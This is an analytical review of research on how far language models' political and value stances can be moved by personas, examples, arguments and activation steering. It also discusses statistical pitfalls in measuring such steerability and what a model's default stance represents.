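Not every study finds that models follow a political system prompt. In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) expanded a 20-question test from 1996 into 200 yes/no questions, half about economic freedom and half about personal freedom. They tested mostly small models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, along with GPT-4.1, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano. They measured *plasticity* as the difference between a model's scores when steered left and when steered right, so the measure doesn't use the model's default score.

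One-sentence system prompts such as "Answer based on a left ideology" barely changed the answers of most models, including GPT-4.1, and some of the changes went in inconsistent directions. Only Gemma 2 2B and the two GPT-5 models moved clearly on both scales. Adding a list of nine topics, including immigration, gun control and healthcare, with a left-wing or right-wing position on each, produced much the same results.

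Next, the researchers moved the politics into the user's message. Every prompt already contained four example questions with answers, on harmless matters such as taking off shoes indoors, to show the model the required format. They replaced these with political questions and gave consistently left-wing or right-wing answers, mixing "yes" and "no" so that the model couldn't copy one word. The model's answers shifted substantially, mostly on economic freedom, and shifted more as the number of examples rose from one to nine.

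A further test casts doubt on some of those shifts. Bianchi and colleagues reversed the 200 questions so that "yes" now meant less freedom. A model that had adopted a political position should have reversed its answers. Most models instead shifted even more than before, but in the wrong direction. Gemma 2 and the GPT-5 models were the exceptions. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the models had seen similar questionnaires in training, or that training discourages certain answers. The examples may also have changed how readily a model said "yes", whatever the question. That would look like a shift in the right direction on one version of the questions and in the wrong direction on the other.

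The last experiment used both versions together, in six languages, with nine political examples. It covered Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3 and four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the mini and nano versions of GPT-5. The two GPT-5 models moved noticeably on both scales in every language. Most of the others moved little, mainly on personal freedom, and Llama 3.3 70B hardly moved in English. So the claim that examples work where system prompts fail is well supported for only a few models, most of which had also followed the system prompt.

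GPT-5's shifts were large when Bianchi and colleagues counted only the more likely answer to each question, but its average probability of "yes" changed much less. Many answers may have been close to 50/50, where a small change in probability is enough to flip them. The researchers also estimated these probabilities from ten samples at the maximum temperature, which makes answers more random and so shrinks any difference between conditions.

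### Reconciling the two studies

Model size explains part of the disagreement. Most of the models that ignored the system prompt were small, and Bućan and colleagues tested no open models that small. But Gemma 2 2B, one of the smallest models, changed its stance a lot, and GPT-4.1 did not.

Prompt length is a weaker explanation than it first appears. The Zagreb personas were 70 to 250 words long, far longer than a one-sentence instruction. But the list of nine positions was around 100 words long and made little difference, and single sentences have moved other models a long way. Törnberg and Schimmel, for example, moved GPT-5 right of centre with a one-sentence asker cue.

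The prompt's content may matter more than its length. The Zagreb personas state general principles that apply to most of the questionnaire. In the other study, the questions measure freedom, so "left" often doesn't settle the answer. For example, it isn't obvious what a left-wing person should say about whether all violent sports should be legal. Positions on nine specific topics don't settle it either.

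The experiments also differed in whether the political steering came through the system prompt or the user prompt, but they don't isolate the effect of that difference. In the system-prompt experiments, the model read four unrelated examples with random answers between the political instruction and the question, which may have weakened the instruction. In the user-prompt experiment, the examples themselves conveyed the political stance. A fair test would compare identical text in the system prompt and in the user's message, with everything else unchanged.

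### Model size and the direction of movement

In *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of model size more systematically. They gave seven open models 200,000 short descriptions of invented people, such as a Sri Lankan athletics coach, and had each model take the Political Compass Test as each person. They repeated the test with "right-authoritarian" added to every description, and again with "left-libertarian", collecting more than 260 million answers in total.

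Without a label, most of the answers still placed the invented people in the libertarian-left quadrant. The three models with 70 billion or more parameters covered between 37% and 49% of the compass, while the four with 7 or 8 billion covered between 14% and 35%. But the average distance from the centre of a model's own distribution was 1.3 to 1.4 points for the large models and over 1.5 for two of the small ones, so wider coverage didn't mean that typical answers varied more. The large models seem to have covered more of the compass because some personas moved their answers to distant parts of it.

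The table shows how far the labels moved each model's average. Each axis is 20 points long, and positive numbers mean movement to the right or towards authority.

| Model | "Right-authoritarian", economic | "Right-authoritarian", social | "Left-libertarian", economic | "Left-libertarian", social |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | +1.42 | +2.66 | +0.68 | −1.25 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +4.52 | +3.71 | −0.74 | −0.95 |
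| Qwen2.5 7B | +1.59 | +1.36 | +2.83 | −0.40 |
| Zephyr 7B | +1.82 | +1.83 | +1.12 | −1.09 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +4.67 | +7.18 | −1.02 | −1.90 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +5.20 | +6.87 | −0.90 | −1.89 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | +5.55 | +6.88 | −1.77 | −2.35 |

All seven models followed the right-authoritarian label, and the large ones moved furthest. The left-libertarian label had smaller effects in most cases, as expected for models that already start in that quadrant. But three of the small models moved to the economic right when told to be left-libertarian, and Qwen2.5 7B moved further right under that label than under the right-authoritarian one. In American usage, "libertarian" usually implies support for free markets, so these models may have responded to that word and not to "left". A two-word label might work much better with an explanation.

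Size doesn't fully explain the shifts either. Llama 3.1 8B moved almost as far to the economic right as the 70-billion-parameter version. The models came from a few families and differed in training as well as size, so Bernardelle and colleagues don't claim a general law. In a small check, GPT-5.1 moved in similar directions.

The personas affected answers even without a label. Business-related descriptions tended to move answers to the economic right, and history-related ones moved them left. Some descriptions openly mentioned politics, so this doesn't prove that an occupation alone is enough to move answers.

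### Arguments in place of instructions

A user can also try to move a model by arguing with it. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*, from January 2026, tested nine models, including GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok-3-mini and DeepSeek, on 24 issues, mostly international disputes. It compared each model's direct answer with its answers after a brief opposing argument, after arguments for both sides, when the question was reversed, and when the question was in the languages of the countries concerned.

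In 118 of the 216 combinations of model and issue, none of these methods changed the stance. The opposing argument changed it in 45 (21%). Mistral 7B changed its stance on 19 issues under at least one method, and Grok-3-mini on five. Every model said that Palestinians are oppressed and that the 2017 blockade of Qatar was unjustified, and no method changed either stance in any model.

The study never told a model to take a side, so it doesn't show that models can't be steered on those two issues. It measures how firmly a model holds a stance when given a counterargument, and a model that holds firm could still argue the opposite case when a persona requires it. The arguments were also extremely short. One was little more than the statement that Russia says it invaded Ukraine to stop NATO.

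Longer arguments had larger effects in *Echoes of Agreement* (Kaur, 2025). The study used GPT-4 to write one argument for and one against each proposition of the Political Compass Test, then gave them to DeepSeek-R1, Llama 3.2, Command R and Mistral. On a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to +2 (strongly agree), a supporting argument raised Mistral's average from −0.28 to 0.79 and Command R's from −0.38 to 0.39. An opposing argument lowered DeepSeek-R1's average from 0.39 to −0.53.

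Some models did not follow this pattern. Supporting arguments hardly changed DeepSeek-R1's answers, and Llama 3.2 agreed slightly *more* when given an opposing argument, though not when the argument came in a second message after it had answered. The prompt asked for the "correct opinion", which may have encouraged the models to treat the argument as evidence about the right answer.

As in the study of 24 issues, some stances were rigid. The models' answers kept supporting government penalties for businesses that mislead the public, for example, but shifted easily on whether punishment should matter more than rehabilitation. Kaur attributes some of the rigidity to safety training. Stances may also be more rigid where few people disagree, since many of the rigid ones are answers that most people would accept.

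### Human rights and personal values

Samway and colleagues found the largest effects of a short system prompt. They used one-sentence personas, one defending individual rights and the other defending government authority. In English, the average difference between the two was 3.10 points out of a possible 4. Another model rated their free-text answers, so the effect of short personas isn't limited to multiple-choice questions.

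Gemma 3 27B moved furthest. Its default rating was 2.27, one of the lowest, but it endorsed almost every restriction when given the persona of a defender of government authority. Claude Sonnet 4 moved least, averaging 2.4 with the same persona. Samway and colleagues found no apparent link between a model's default rating and how easily it could be steered.

The researchers repeated the test in Romanian and Chinese. On average, the models were most steerable in English, but Claude Sonnet 4 moved least in English. The researchers suggest that its safety training makes it resist such instructions in English but carries over less well to other languages. If so, an English-only test would make Claude look more resistant than it is for many of its users.

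*VALUEFLOW* (Kim, Hyeon and colleagues, 2026) extended the question to 32 values, duties and rights, such as benevolence, security and hedonism. The researchers told ten models to answer as someone who strongly values, slightly values, slightly rejects or strongly rejects each one. A judge model ranked every answer among five reference texts, and the researchers converted the rankings into a score from −10 to 10. Grok 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemma 3 27B and GLM-4 32B moved furthest. GPT-4.1 and several others were in the middle. Claude Sonnet 4 and Phi-4 moved least, especially when told to reject a value such as benevolence.

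How far the models could be steered also depended on the value. Conformity barely moved in either direction, while hedonism was easy to raise and hard to lower. Security mostly moved down, because the models strongly endorsed it by default. When the researchers set targets for five values at once, the one with the strongest positive target dominated. A model told to embrace universalism and strongly reject benevolence, a closely related value, usually ended up roughly neutral on benevolence. Models in the Zagreb audit had similar trouble with unusual political combinations.

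Kim and colleagues also tried steering with example texts that express a value instead of explicit instructions. The examples generally had weaker effects at the extremes. Bianchi and colleagues had found the opposite, so examples don't always steer models better than instructions.

### Which results recur

Explicit personas moved most large models a long way in the requested direction on economics, authority and human rights. The clearest exception is GPT-4.1, which responded weakly to one-sentence political prompts. Small models were less predictable, and two studies found that some moved in the wrong direction. Trouble with unusual combinations also recurred across questionnaires and models.

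The ranking of models is much less stable. The table compares five developers across four studies. A blank cell means the study didn't test the developer's models or gave no clear position for them.

| Developer | Dispersion, Bućan and colleagues | Difference between personas, Samway and colleagues | Steering of values, Kim and colleagues | Issues on which the stance changed, *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* |
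|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 4th of 7 | Claude Sonnet 4: smallest | Claude Sonnet 4: weak | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 3rd of 7 | | GPT-4.1: moderate | GPT-5: 9 of 24 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite: 6th of 7 | Gemma 3 27B: largest | Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3 27B: strong | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 12 of 24 |
| xAI | Grok 4.3: 5th of 7 | | Grok 4: strong | Grok-3-mini: 5 of 24 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3.1: 7th of 7 | | | DeepSeek: 9 of 24 |

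Claude Sonnet 4 resisted steering in both studies that tested it, and Gemma 3 27B was highly steerable in both. These are the only cases in the table where two studies tested the same model with personas or similar instructions. Most of the differences between studies could come from the model version as easily as from the method. For example, Grok-3-mini, Grok 4 and Grok 4.3 are different models, and a small model's resistance to counterarguments is weak evidence of how a larger one will respond to a persona.

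Even closely related models can rank very differently in how far they move. DeepSeek V3.1 moved least of the seven models in the Zagreb audit, but DeepSeek-R1 was one of the two that moved furthest when Törnberg and Schimmel described the person asking as a conservative Republican.

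## Can steerability be separated from where the model starts?

Where a model starts and how easily it moves are different properties in principle. A model could lean strongly left and still follow every conservative instruction, or sit in the centre and ignore them all. The two are hard to tell apart in data because a shift is the steered position minus the default. A small shift alone doesn't show whether the model's default was already near the end of the scale or the model resisted steering even though it had room to move. Miehling and colleagues distinguish these two effects.

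### Room to move

A third invented model, C, gives the left-coded answer 95% of the time by default and 65% of the time when told to answer as a conservative. The table compares it with model A.

| | Model A | Model C |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 70% | 95% |
| Told to answer as a conservative | 20% | 65% |
| Shift in percentage points | 50 | 30 |
| Shift as a share of the available room | 71% | 32% |
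| Shift in log-odds | 2.23 | 2.33 |

A looks far more steerable in percentage points and as a share of the available room, but C moves slightly further in log-odds. The instruction divides A's odds of a left-coded answer by about nine (from 7:3 to 1:4) and C's by about ten (from 19:1 to 13:7). If a prompt works like evidence, as Bigelow and colleagues propose, the instruction has about the same force on both models, and C ends up further left because it started further left.

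In a real experiment with 100 answers per prompt, C's small lead could be sampling error. The 95% interval for the shift would run from about 1.3 to 3.3 for C and from 1.6 to 2.9 for A. C's interval is wider because only five of its 100 default answers would be right-coded.

The choice of log-odds is also an assumption. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect*, which is about human judgements, explains that the effects of two factors can simply add up on one scale and interact on another. "The instruction works better on A than on C" is an interaction of this kind, which appears in percentages but disappears in log-odds.

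A log-odds transformation also can't recover differences that a questionnaire fails to record. *Robustness of statistical methods when measure is affected by ceiling and/or floor* simulated two groups that really differed, and pushed their answers towards one end of a rating scale. The measured difference shrank towards zero, even after the transformation. If a model already picks "strongly agree" every time, the data can't show that an instruction made it more inclined to agree.

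Ceilings affect how lopsided the models' response to partisan askers appears. Törnberg and Schimmel report the share of questions on which each of six models was closer to Democrats. The midpoint of the models' range is 73.5% by default, 89% with a progressive asker and 28.5% with a conservative one. The conservative cue therefore moves the midpoint by 45 points and the progressive cue by 15.5, a ratio of about 2.9. In log-odds, the shifts are 1.94 and 1.07, and the ratio falls to about 1.8.

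This calculation is an illustration rather than a reanalysis, because it uses the midpoint of a range in place of the average of six models and treats the share of questions on which a model is closer to Democrats as the probability of an answer. It suggests that a good part of the asymmetry in the shares arises because the models start on the left and have little room to move further left, and that a roughly twofold difference remains after accounting for this.

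Törnberg and Schimmel's own ratio of eight uses a different measure, the change in average Wasserstein distance to the asker's party, which was 0.081 for the conservative cue and 0.010 for the progressive one. This measure is also limited, because the models gave one answer per question, whereas Democrats disagree among themselves. If Democrats split 80/20 between two options, even the best single answer is 0.2 away from them, so a model can be as close as possible while the distance is still well above zero.

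Dividing by a number as small as 0.010 also makes the ratio unstable. When Törnberg and Schimmel averaged four runs, the progressive cue's effect on the distance to Democrats was 0.000, which would make the ratio infinite. The difference between the two cues' effects on that distance is much more stable, at 0.150 to 0.161 depending on the run. The models clearly moved more for the conservative asker, but the "eight times" figure is unreliable.

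### The Zagreb "asymmetry paradox"

Bućan and colleagues found that the direction in which models move more easily can depend on whether one measures *displacement* or *proximity*. Displacement is how far a persona moves a model from its default. Proximity is how far the model then is from the end of the scale that the persona points to, so a low number means that it got close. The table gives averages over the seven models for the most extreme personas.

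| Persona | Displacement | Distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |
| Libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |

Models seem easier to steer to the economic right than to the left when steerability is measured by displacement, or how far the model moves, but the left-wing persona was more successful when measured by proximity, or how close the model ends up to the target position. Bućan and colleagues call this a paradox and explain it by the models' starting positions. Six of the seven models start on the economic left and all seven start on the progressive side of the society scale, so right-wing and authoritarian personas have to move them further. They warn that studies reporting greater steerability to the right "may be describing baseline geometry rather than differential compliance".

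If the distance between a model's starting point and the persona's target explained everything, the persona that started closer to its target should move the model less and still finish at least as close to its target as the other persona. That happened on the economic scale. On the society scale, the libertarian persona started closer to its target but finished ten points further from it than the authoritarian persona did from its own. The models' starting points can't account for that result.

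The society scale may be a poor test because it runs from tradition to progress, and a libertarian can want the state to stay out of family and religious life without favouring social change. The government scale, which runs from authority to liberty, fits these personas better, and the models start near its middle, at about 56. The authoritarian persona moved them down by 49.9 points, or 89% of the distance to the end of the scale. The libertarian persona moved them up by 29.3 points, or 67% of the distance to the other end. A shift of 89% in that direction would have been about 39 points.

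So on this scale a real asymmetry remains after allowing for the starting point. Bućan and colleagues agree that it is real, but describe it as a difference in magnitude, since every persona moved the models in the expected direction. The asymmetry still may not be a property of the models. Each persona had only one text, and the authoritarian, for whom order is "sanctified", may be a more single-minded character than the libertarian. The questionnaire could also contain statements on which even a radical libertarian would side with the government.

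### Why the default correlates with the shift

Starting points also affect Törnberg and Schimmel's argument that the models accommodate their audience. That argument rests partly on the correlation of 0.80 between default left lean and rightward shift. They also report a correlation of −0.79 between left lean and the leftward shift under the progressive cue.

Correlations like these arise almost by construction, because the default appears in both of the quantities that the researcher is correlating. Statisticians call this *mathematical coupling*. Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, discuss it for stroke patients, whose recovery seems to depend on how impaired they were at first. The relationship is

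correlation of default with change = (r·s₂ − s₁) / √(s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

where s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the default and steered positions, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose the two positions are unrelated (r = 0) and equally spread out (s₁ = s₂). The formula then gives −1/√2, or −0.71. For six models with unrelated positions, the two correlations that Törnberg and Schimmel report would therefore come out at about +0.71 and −0.71 (the sign depends on which direction counts as positive). The observed values are hardly different. With only six models, the 95% interval around 0.80 runs from roughly −0.03 to 0.98.

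Measurement error makes the problem worse. If chance puts a model's measured default too far left, its measured shift to the right will be too large by the same amount. *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable* describes trials in which blood-pressure drugs appeared to work best for patients with very high readings, a pattern that disappeared under suitable analysis. Measurement error is probably a minor problem for Törnberg and Schimmel, who averaged over 500 questions, but it could be serious for an audit with a few dozen.

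A common remedy, which Goldsmith and colleagues trace to the statistician Oldham, is to correlate the change with the average of the default and steered positions instead of the default alone. This correlation is zero whenever the spread of positions is the same before and after steering, whatever r is. Törnberg and Schimmel publish each model's distance from Democrats on the 30 most partisan questions. The correlation between left lean and rightward shift in their data is 0.83, but it is −0.41 with Oldham's method.

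That doesn't establish the opposite pattern, because six models are too few and Oldham's method has a weakness. If models differ in steerability for reasons unrelated to their defaults, steering will spread them out, which is enough to produce a correlation of this sign. But the exercise does show that the 0.80 isn't enough to support Törnberg and Schimmel's argument.

The models differed in how they responded to the conservative cue, not only in where they started. On the 30 questions, their distances from Democrats ranged from 0.17 to 0.31 by default and from 0.65 to 0.82 under the cue, so they ended up slightly further apart. If the cue had simply replaced each model's stance with the same stock conservative one, they would have ended up closer together.

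### Neutral answers

On questionnaires with a neutral option, a model's measured stance can also shift because it stops choosing that option and takes a side. In the Zagreb audit, models gave neutral answers 6% to 82% of the time by default, but less than 1% of the time on average under the most extreme authoritarian and libertarian personas.

Suppose a left-coded answer scores 100, a neutral one 50 and a right-coded one 0. By default, one model gives 80% neutral answers, 15% left-coded and 5% right-coded, for an average score of 55. Another gives 75% left-coded answers and 25% right-coded, for an average of 75. For both models, three quarters of the non-neutral answers are left-coded. Suppose also that both give 25% left-coded answers under a conservative persona and 95% under a progressive one, with no neutral answers under either.

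| | Often neutral | Never neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Default score | 55 | 75 |
| Shift under the conservative persona | 30 to the right | 50 to the right |
| Shift under the progressive persona | 40 to the left | 20 to the left |

The first model seems easier to move left and the second easier to move right, although their answers differ only in how often they abstain by default. If the first model had started taking sides without changing which side it preferred, its score would have risen from 55 to 75. That 20-point rise accounts for half of its 40-point move to the left, and it means that the 30-point move to the right understates how much the model's preference changed.

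As with the default alone, the solution is to measure how often the model takes a side separately from which side it takes. Steering can affect each differently. In the example, the log-odds of choosing the left when taking a side shift by 2.20 to the right and 1.85 to the left in both models. However, if 80% of a model's answers are neutral, only 20 in 100 can be used to measure which side it takes. Those answers may also come from unusual questions, such as those where most people agree, so the comparison should match each question with itself.

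### Starting from the middle

The simplest way to rule out a ceiling is to use questions on which the model has no preference by default. Blandfort, Karayil and colleagues (2026) did this with five models, including GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2, in *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs*. In their main test, a model had to choose which of two groups to save from death, such as three young people or five old ones. They asked with no cue, with a cue favouring one group, such as "I personally would prefer to save [group A]", and with the same cue naming the other group. They measured the shift towards each group in log-odds.

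The default was statistically indistinguishable from an even split in 135 conditions (combinations of a model, a pair of groups and a type of cue). In 44% of these, the two mirrored cues had significantly different effects. On BBQ, a benchmark on social stereotypes, the figure was 39%, or 29% after correcting for the large number of tests, but there were only 28 such conditions. On DailyDilemmas, a set of everyday moral choices, it was 9%, not far above the 5% expected by chance. Blandfort and colleagues point out that an even split is harder to interpret on DailyDilemmas because the two options express different values.

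Group sizes in the saving test varied, and models usually saved the larger group, so the even split included near-certain choices in opposite directions that cancelled out. This limits how precisely one can interpret the size of the shifts. But the design was balanced, so both cues had about the same room to shift the choices, and a ceiling effect can't easily explain why one cue worked better.

Sometimes a cue moved the model in the opposite direction from the one intended. By default, GPT-5.2 chose the young group in 57% of its answers. This rose to 90% when the user preferred to save the young, but it also rose, to 70%, when the user preferred to save the *old*. In log-odds, the model moved towards the young by 1.86 under the first cue and by 0.55 under the second. The same thing happened with all ten rewordings, so a particular choice of words doesn't explain it. Neither the default score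 nor the gap between the two steered results, which is 20 points in the expected direction, could have predicted this effect.

Blandfort and colleagues also tested whether defaults predict asymmetry across all 1,498 conditions. Within each benchmark, the strength of the default preference explained 7% to 12% of the variation in the size of the asymmetry. On BBQ and DailyDilemmas, models were easier to push away from their default preference (correlations of −0.37 and −0.36), but in the saving test they were easier to push further towards it (+0.26).

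The negative correlations call for some caution, because coupling affects this measure too. The asymmetry is the shift towards one option minus the shift towards the other. Both shifts are measured from the default, so the asymmetry equals the sum of the log-odds under the two cues minus twice the default log-odds. Any error in the default therefore lowers the correlation. The positive result in the saving test is harder to explain away because it goes against this bias.

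### One intercept and two slopes

These problems suggest measuring the two quantities together, in a model that has a separate term for each:

log-odds of the left-coded answer = a + b_P × (strength of the progressive instruction) − b_C × (strength of the conservative instruction)

Both strengths are zero when there is no instruction, so the intercept *a* is the default stance. The slopes b_P and b_C are the model's *elasticity* in each direction (Ji and colleagues use the term differently). For a single instruction of strength 1, the elasticity is the shift in log-odds.

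Models A and B both have an intercept of 0.85, but their elasticities towards the conservative answer are 2.23 and 0.44. Model C has nearly the same elasticity as A but a higher intercept, 2.94. If C had exactly A's elasticity, the instruction would take it from 95% to 67%, close to the 65% in the example.

The slope score for activation steering is a precedent. *Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) computed it from interventions at seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the intervention had the opposite of its intended effect. But a single line averages the two directions, so for model A it would give a slope of about 1.79 and hide the difference between 2.23 in one direction and 1.35 in the other.

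Bigelow and colleagues' additive formula also keeps the starting point separate. It predicts how many examples a model needs before a persona becomes more likely than not, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the observed numbers. A model that starts further from the persona needs more examples. In the formula, each further example adds less than the one before, so ten examples have less than ten times the effect of one.

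To estimate the intercept and slopes for political stances, a researcher needs the following:

- The same questions under no instruction, a progressive instruction and a conservative one, with the two instructions matched as closely as possible in length, tone and strength.
- Several strengths in each direction, to check whether the response keeps rising.
- Plenty of questions with defaults between, say, 30% and 70%, where log-odds are easiest to estimate and neither direction has much more room.
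- Separate samples for choosing those questions and for measuring the default. Otherwise the researcher will select some questions that only looked balanced by chance.

Questions with balanced defaults aren't typical, and a model may be easiest to steer on them, so it is worth checking whether the slopes are similar for questions with stronger defaults.

### Where the model breaks down

The formula assumes that an instruction adds the same amount to the log-odds wherever the model starts. A persona strong enough to replace the model's stance altogether would violate this assumption. If every model gives the left-coded answer 10% of the time when playing a hardline conservative, one that starts at 90% shifts by 4.39 in log-odds and one that starts at 50% shifts by 2.20. The first model has a larger elasticity only because of its default, which the method was meant to avoid, and it isn't more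 steerable in any useful sense. If the steered positions bunch together in this way, it makes more sense to report where the persona takes the models than how far they moved.

Matching the instructions is harder in politics than in Blandfort and colleagues' test, where swapping two words gives an exact mirror image. "Progressive Democrat" and "conservative Republican" have the same grammar but may not be equally far from the centre. Any difference between b_P and b_C therefore depends on both the model and the pair of instructions. The difference is more convincing if it persists across several pairs written by different people.

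A slope can also hide saturation. Suppose one model shifts by 1.0, 2.0 and 2.0 in log-odds under instructions of strength 1, 2 and 3, and another shifts by 0.79, 1.57 and 2.36. The best-fitting line through the default has a slope of 0.79 for both, but the first model shifts more at strengths 1 and 2 and then stops, while the second is still shifting at strength 3. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) points out that, in general, a slope can't distinguish a change in the largest attainable effect from a change in the dose needed to attain it. It also notes that the 2024 study of steering vectors found similar overall trends whichever range of strengths it used, so in practice the slope isn't always misleading.

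With political personas, the strengths are also just labels. Nobody knows whether the step from a "moderate" to a "medium" leftist is as large as the step from "medium" to "revolutionary". Five of the seven Zagreb models moved back on the economic scale at that last step, so a straight line would describe them badly. Reporting the shift under each named instruction is safer than reporting a slope through all of them.

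Even that shift has no definite value when one of the probabilities is 0% or 100%. In Blandfort and colleagues' test of rewordings, Llama 3.3 70B always chose the young group when the user preferred it, and a probability of 100% has infinite log-odds. They add half an answer to each count to keep the log-odds finite. The log-odds are then 5.3 for 100 answers out of 100 and 7.6 for 1,000 out of 1,000, although the model has behaved the same way in both cases. An elasticity based on such a result is best read as a minimum.

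## Does the default show what the model itself thinks?

Measuring a model's default and its elasticity accurately doesn't show whose opinion the default is. One view is that training gave the model a real, lasting disposition towards certain answers, which a persona or an asker cue temporarily overrides. Another is that the default belongs to a character, usually a helpful assistant, that the model plays when the prompt doesn't call for a different one.

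The third position is that the model has no opinion, only a learned rule about which answers go with which contexts, and that a prompt without political information is one more context. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026), which uses models to reconstruct people's votes from their demographic profiles, describes such a rule as "an implicit mapping from context" to plausible beliefs and choices. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) similarly treats cultural patterns in models' output as regularities of behaviour and denies that they are internalised beliefs.

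The first and third positions can both be true. A disposition, in the ordinary sense, is a tendency to do something under given conditions, as glass tends to break when struck. A rule that maps contexts to answers includes such a disposition for the context with no steering. The two positions disagree only if the first makes a stronger claim, for instance that the default persists while the model plays a role, or affects its output even when nobody asks for an opinion.

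*Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* found two issues on which no model's stance moved, which suggests a standing tendency. But on disputes between countries that speak different languages, models tended to support the side whose language the prompt used, which looks more like a rule that ties the stance to the context.

### The assistant as a role

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives the best-known version of the second position. A hidden prompt describes a helpful assistant, and the model continues the text as such a character plausibly would. The conversation then extends or overwrites that description, so a user can lead the model into a very different role. The comparison with an actor is imperfect, they say, because the model keeps many possible characters open instead of choosing one in advance, and each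 new line of the conversation makes some of them less likely.

They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who has to think of an object picks one and sticks to it, whereas a model gives answers consistent with its earlier ones without ever picking an object. A user can check this by giving up, asking what the object was, and regenerating the reply. The model will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the previous answers.

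The same check works for opinions. A model that gives the left-coded answer in 70 of 100 fresh conversations does not have a settled view in this sense. But many defaults are much more settled. For example, regenerating an answer from text-davinci-003 would rarely change it.

Shanahan and colleagues focus on models before training on human feedback, so their claim that a model has no "true authentic voice" applies less clearly to chat models. Still, a stable answer could come from either a disposition or a role, because a well-defined character would also give the same answer every time.

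Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) reject the idea of a model as an individual in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They prefer the term "perspective" to "character" because a model can also continue a log file or a computer program, which has no single human author. They think every prompt induces some perspective, even if it wasn't meant to.

Researchers gave a 2023 version of ChatGPT two questionnaires, one measuring ten personal values and the other six cultural values, in contexts unrelated to values. In one experiment, the model first read a Wikipedia paragraph about a music genre. In another, it first had a short conversation about a topic such as chess or grammar. In a third, the question was formatted as computer code or another type of text. The researchers repeated each questionnaire with the answers in 50 random orders. They tested the effect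 of each type of context on each of the 16 values, and it was statistically significant in 45 of the 48 cases. For example, the model scored lower on benevolence when the question was formatted as a C++ program than when it was asked in a chat.

With 50 repetitions, even a small shift can be statistically significant, but Kovač and colleagues report that these shifts were larger than those people show over years of development. This is good evidence against treating one questionnaire score as this model's personality. It is weaker evidence that models have no default, because irrelevant changes can alter how strongly a model leans without changing which side it leans toward, as rewording did with GPT-3.5.

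Their measure of how well a model adopts a requested perspective is also of interest, because it largely removes the default. The researchers ask the model to adopt each value in turn, and compute

controllability = average score on the requested values − average score on the other values

They then average this over all the requests. Suppose a model ignores every request and always scores 0.9 on agreeableness and 0.5 on four other traits. It gets +0.4 when the request is for agreeableness and −0.1 for each of the other four, so its average is zero. A high default on one trait therefore can't be mistaken for steerability, as it could be if they only counted matching answers.

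*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives the second position some support from evidence inside the model. It links the default assistant character to a direction in the model's *activations*, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. This direction seems to encode properties of the assistant and of the character types it draws on. A model's place along this direction is "somewhat fragile". Deliberate prompting can push the model away from the assistant end, and the model can drift away in certain natural conversations. If the default stance is the assistant's stance, it might drift too, although the existence of the direction doesn't establish that the stance is connected to it.

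### A political direction in the activations

Researchers have also looked for political positions in models' activations. In *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, Kim, Evans and Schein (2025) asked three small open models to write a statement by each of the 552 people who served in the US Congress of 2019–2021 or as president at that time. Political scientists score these politicians from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative) based on their voting records, and the researchers tried to predict those scores from the models' activations.

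The researchers looked at *attention heads*, the components that bring in information from earlier words. For each of the 1,024 heads in Llama 2 7B, they fitted a *linear probe*, which multiplies each of the head's activations by a weight and adds up the results. The weights define a direction, and the sum is the model's position along it. On politicians the probes had not seen, predictions from the best heads had rank correlations of about 0.85 with the real scores, compared with about 0.15 when the researchers shuffled the scores. More flexible, non-linear probes did hardly any better, so the researchers call the representation linear.

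The same probes predicted the political slant of 400 news outlets when the models wrote in each outlet's voice (correlations of 0.72 to 0.80), so the models hadn't just memorised the politicians' scores.

Kim and colleagues then changed the activations while the models wrote short statements on nine issues:

new activation = old activation + α × σ × direction

σ is the usual spread of the head's activations, and α sets the strength and direction of the steering. The texts became more conservative as α rose and more liberal as it fell, most reliably on immigration and abortion. When α was zero, all three models leaned liberal.

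This is strong evidence that the models can be steered. They have an internal direction that tracks political perspective, and steering along it changes what they write. But the researchers found the direction by asking the models to speak for other people, so it represents the politics of the voice in the text. A novelist must be able to tell socialists from monarchists to write both convincingly, whatever the novelist's own politics. A model with no leaning of its own would also need such a direction to write in different political voices.

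One of their examples supports this interpretation. When a model wrote a balanced essay on immigration, the probe gave a liberal reading during the arguments in favour and a conservative reading during the arguments against. The reading changed with the sentence the model was writing, so it can't reflect a fixed position that the model holds throughout the essay.

### The same direction in other languages

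In *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models*, Gurgurov, Trinley and colleagues (2025) used a similar method on Llama 3.1 8B. They computed the difference between the model's average activations on liberal and conservative texts. Adding this difference to a quarter of the attention heads moved the model's score on the Political Compass Test in the intended direction under all 11 wordings of the prompt. It also worked on the Turkish, Romanian, Slovenian and French versions of the test, even though the texts were in English.

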